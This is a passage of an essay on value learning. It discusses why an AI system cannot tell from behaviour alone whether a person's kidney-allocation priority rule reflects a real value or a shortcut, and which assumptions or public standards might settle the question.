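In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that behaviour alone can't settle questions such as whether a person's rule is a value or a shortcut, however much data a program has. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns it into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and shortcuts. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

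Four combinations of values and procedures produce the same kidney choices for every possible pair of patients. The table applies them to A and B from the last example.

| What the person values | How the person chooses | Person's choice | Better choice by the person's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years first, then waiting, then dependents | Takes the patient who ranks higher | A | A |
| A weighted sum with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 | Checks attributes from the largest weight to the smallest and stops at the first difference | A | B |
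| The reverse of the strict priority order | Takes the patient who ranks lower | A | B |
| Nothing, so all patients are equally good | Follows the priority rule out of habit | A | Either |

The first two rows are the serious candidates, and they lead to different decisions about who should get the kidney. Collecting more choices between patients can't show which is right, because the person would make the same choices in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is trivial, since the planner can produce the same behaviour for every reward function.

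Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the procedure together. Any combination that produces the behaviour also describes it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The combination in the last row is close to the simplest possible, because it consists of the behaviour and an empty set of values, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The third row only reverses both the values and the procedure of the first, so it is about as simple.

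In the kidney example, simplicity even counts against the weighted sum, because its program must specify three weights although the choices depend only on their order. But if the rule were a shortcut, the system would need to know those weights.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable account of someone's values and biases would be much more complicated than the empty one. For example, it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. They present this as a conjecture. But even if a reasonable account turned out to be simple, its reverse would be about equally simple.

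Nobody seriously believes the person wants patients to die sooner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes, and that these go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building some of them into the learning program. If we assume that the person wants patients to live longer and doesn't choose merely out of habit, we can rule out the last two rows. But we still can't tell from these assumptions whether the priority in the first row is a value or a shortcut for the weighted sum in the second.

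Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a stronger assumption, called resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time and attention. A program that assumes this would look for shortcuts that save enough effort to justify the bad decisions they cause. It would reject the third row, since nobody pursues a goal efficiently by always choosing the worse option. But it would accept both of the first two rows. Someone who gives life years real priority has no reason to look further once the gains differ, and someone who values a weighted sum may save enough effort by stopping there to justify an occasional mistake.

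Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. This might help if people abandon the priority when they have more time or when a computer does the arithmetic. But the reactions to the hospital manager show that a quick answer can also reflect a firm value. And on the divisive kidney pairs that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, people were slower when they gave their less frequent answer, so the extra weight would favour the choice that a person usually rejected.

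### Should the system follow the person's preferences?

Even if the priority expresses a preference, it may not be the right target for the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe decisions as having three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several values, combines these evaluations into a ranking where possible, and then chooses. They mention a lexicographic order as one way to combine the evaluations. On this view, the priority rule could be a way of settling a conflict between values in a particular context, rather than a basic value or a shortcut. The same person might put life years first when allocating kidneys and waiting time first when allocating school places. A system that copied the rule from one context to the other would then get their preferences wrong.

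They accept that a single score can work in narrow contexts where people are willing to weigh their values against each other, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Kidney allocation is narrow too, but it involves the kind of sharp moral dilemma they exclude. They propose that systems with a social role follow standards appropriate to that role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A person's priority for life years would then be one contribution to a debate about how to allocate kidneys, and the system would not have to obey it.

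This proposal is more convincing for a public system than for a personal one. If someone asks an assistant to find a flat and puts having a lift above everything else, the assistant has a good reason to comply, because that person will live with most of the drawbacks. When a public system allocates a kidney, the patient who doesn't get it is harmed and may reject the priority.

Even if the target changes, a public standard still has to specify whether a long enough wait can make up for a smaller gain in life years. Baron and Leshner warn that people with conflicting absolute values can make a decision impossible, and that averaging what people are willing to pay lets one person who claims an infinite value determine the result. Some participants would therefore have to check whether their priorities are as strict as they say, for example by considering small probabilities and possible exceptions.

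There is also a case for copying the rule even if it doesn't express a value. People may want to understand how a system reaches its decisions, and a priority order is easy to explain and check. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* makes the related argument that whether machines decide the way people do may matter even more than whether they reach the same decisions. But a weighted sum can also be explained, and a patient who misses out on a kidney because of a shortcut may not think it's fairer just because it's easy to follow.

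Of the 20 people interviewed for that study, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with significant human oversight. When the priority rule and every plausible set of trade-offs favour the same patient, a system could decide by itself. Otherwise, as may happen with A and B, it could show people the years of life and years of waiting at stake and leave the decision to them.
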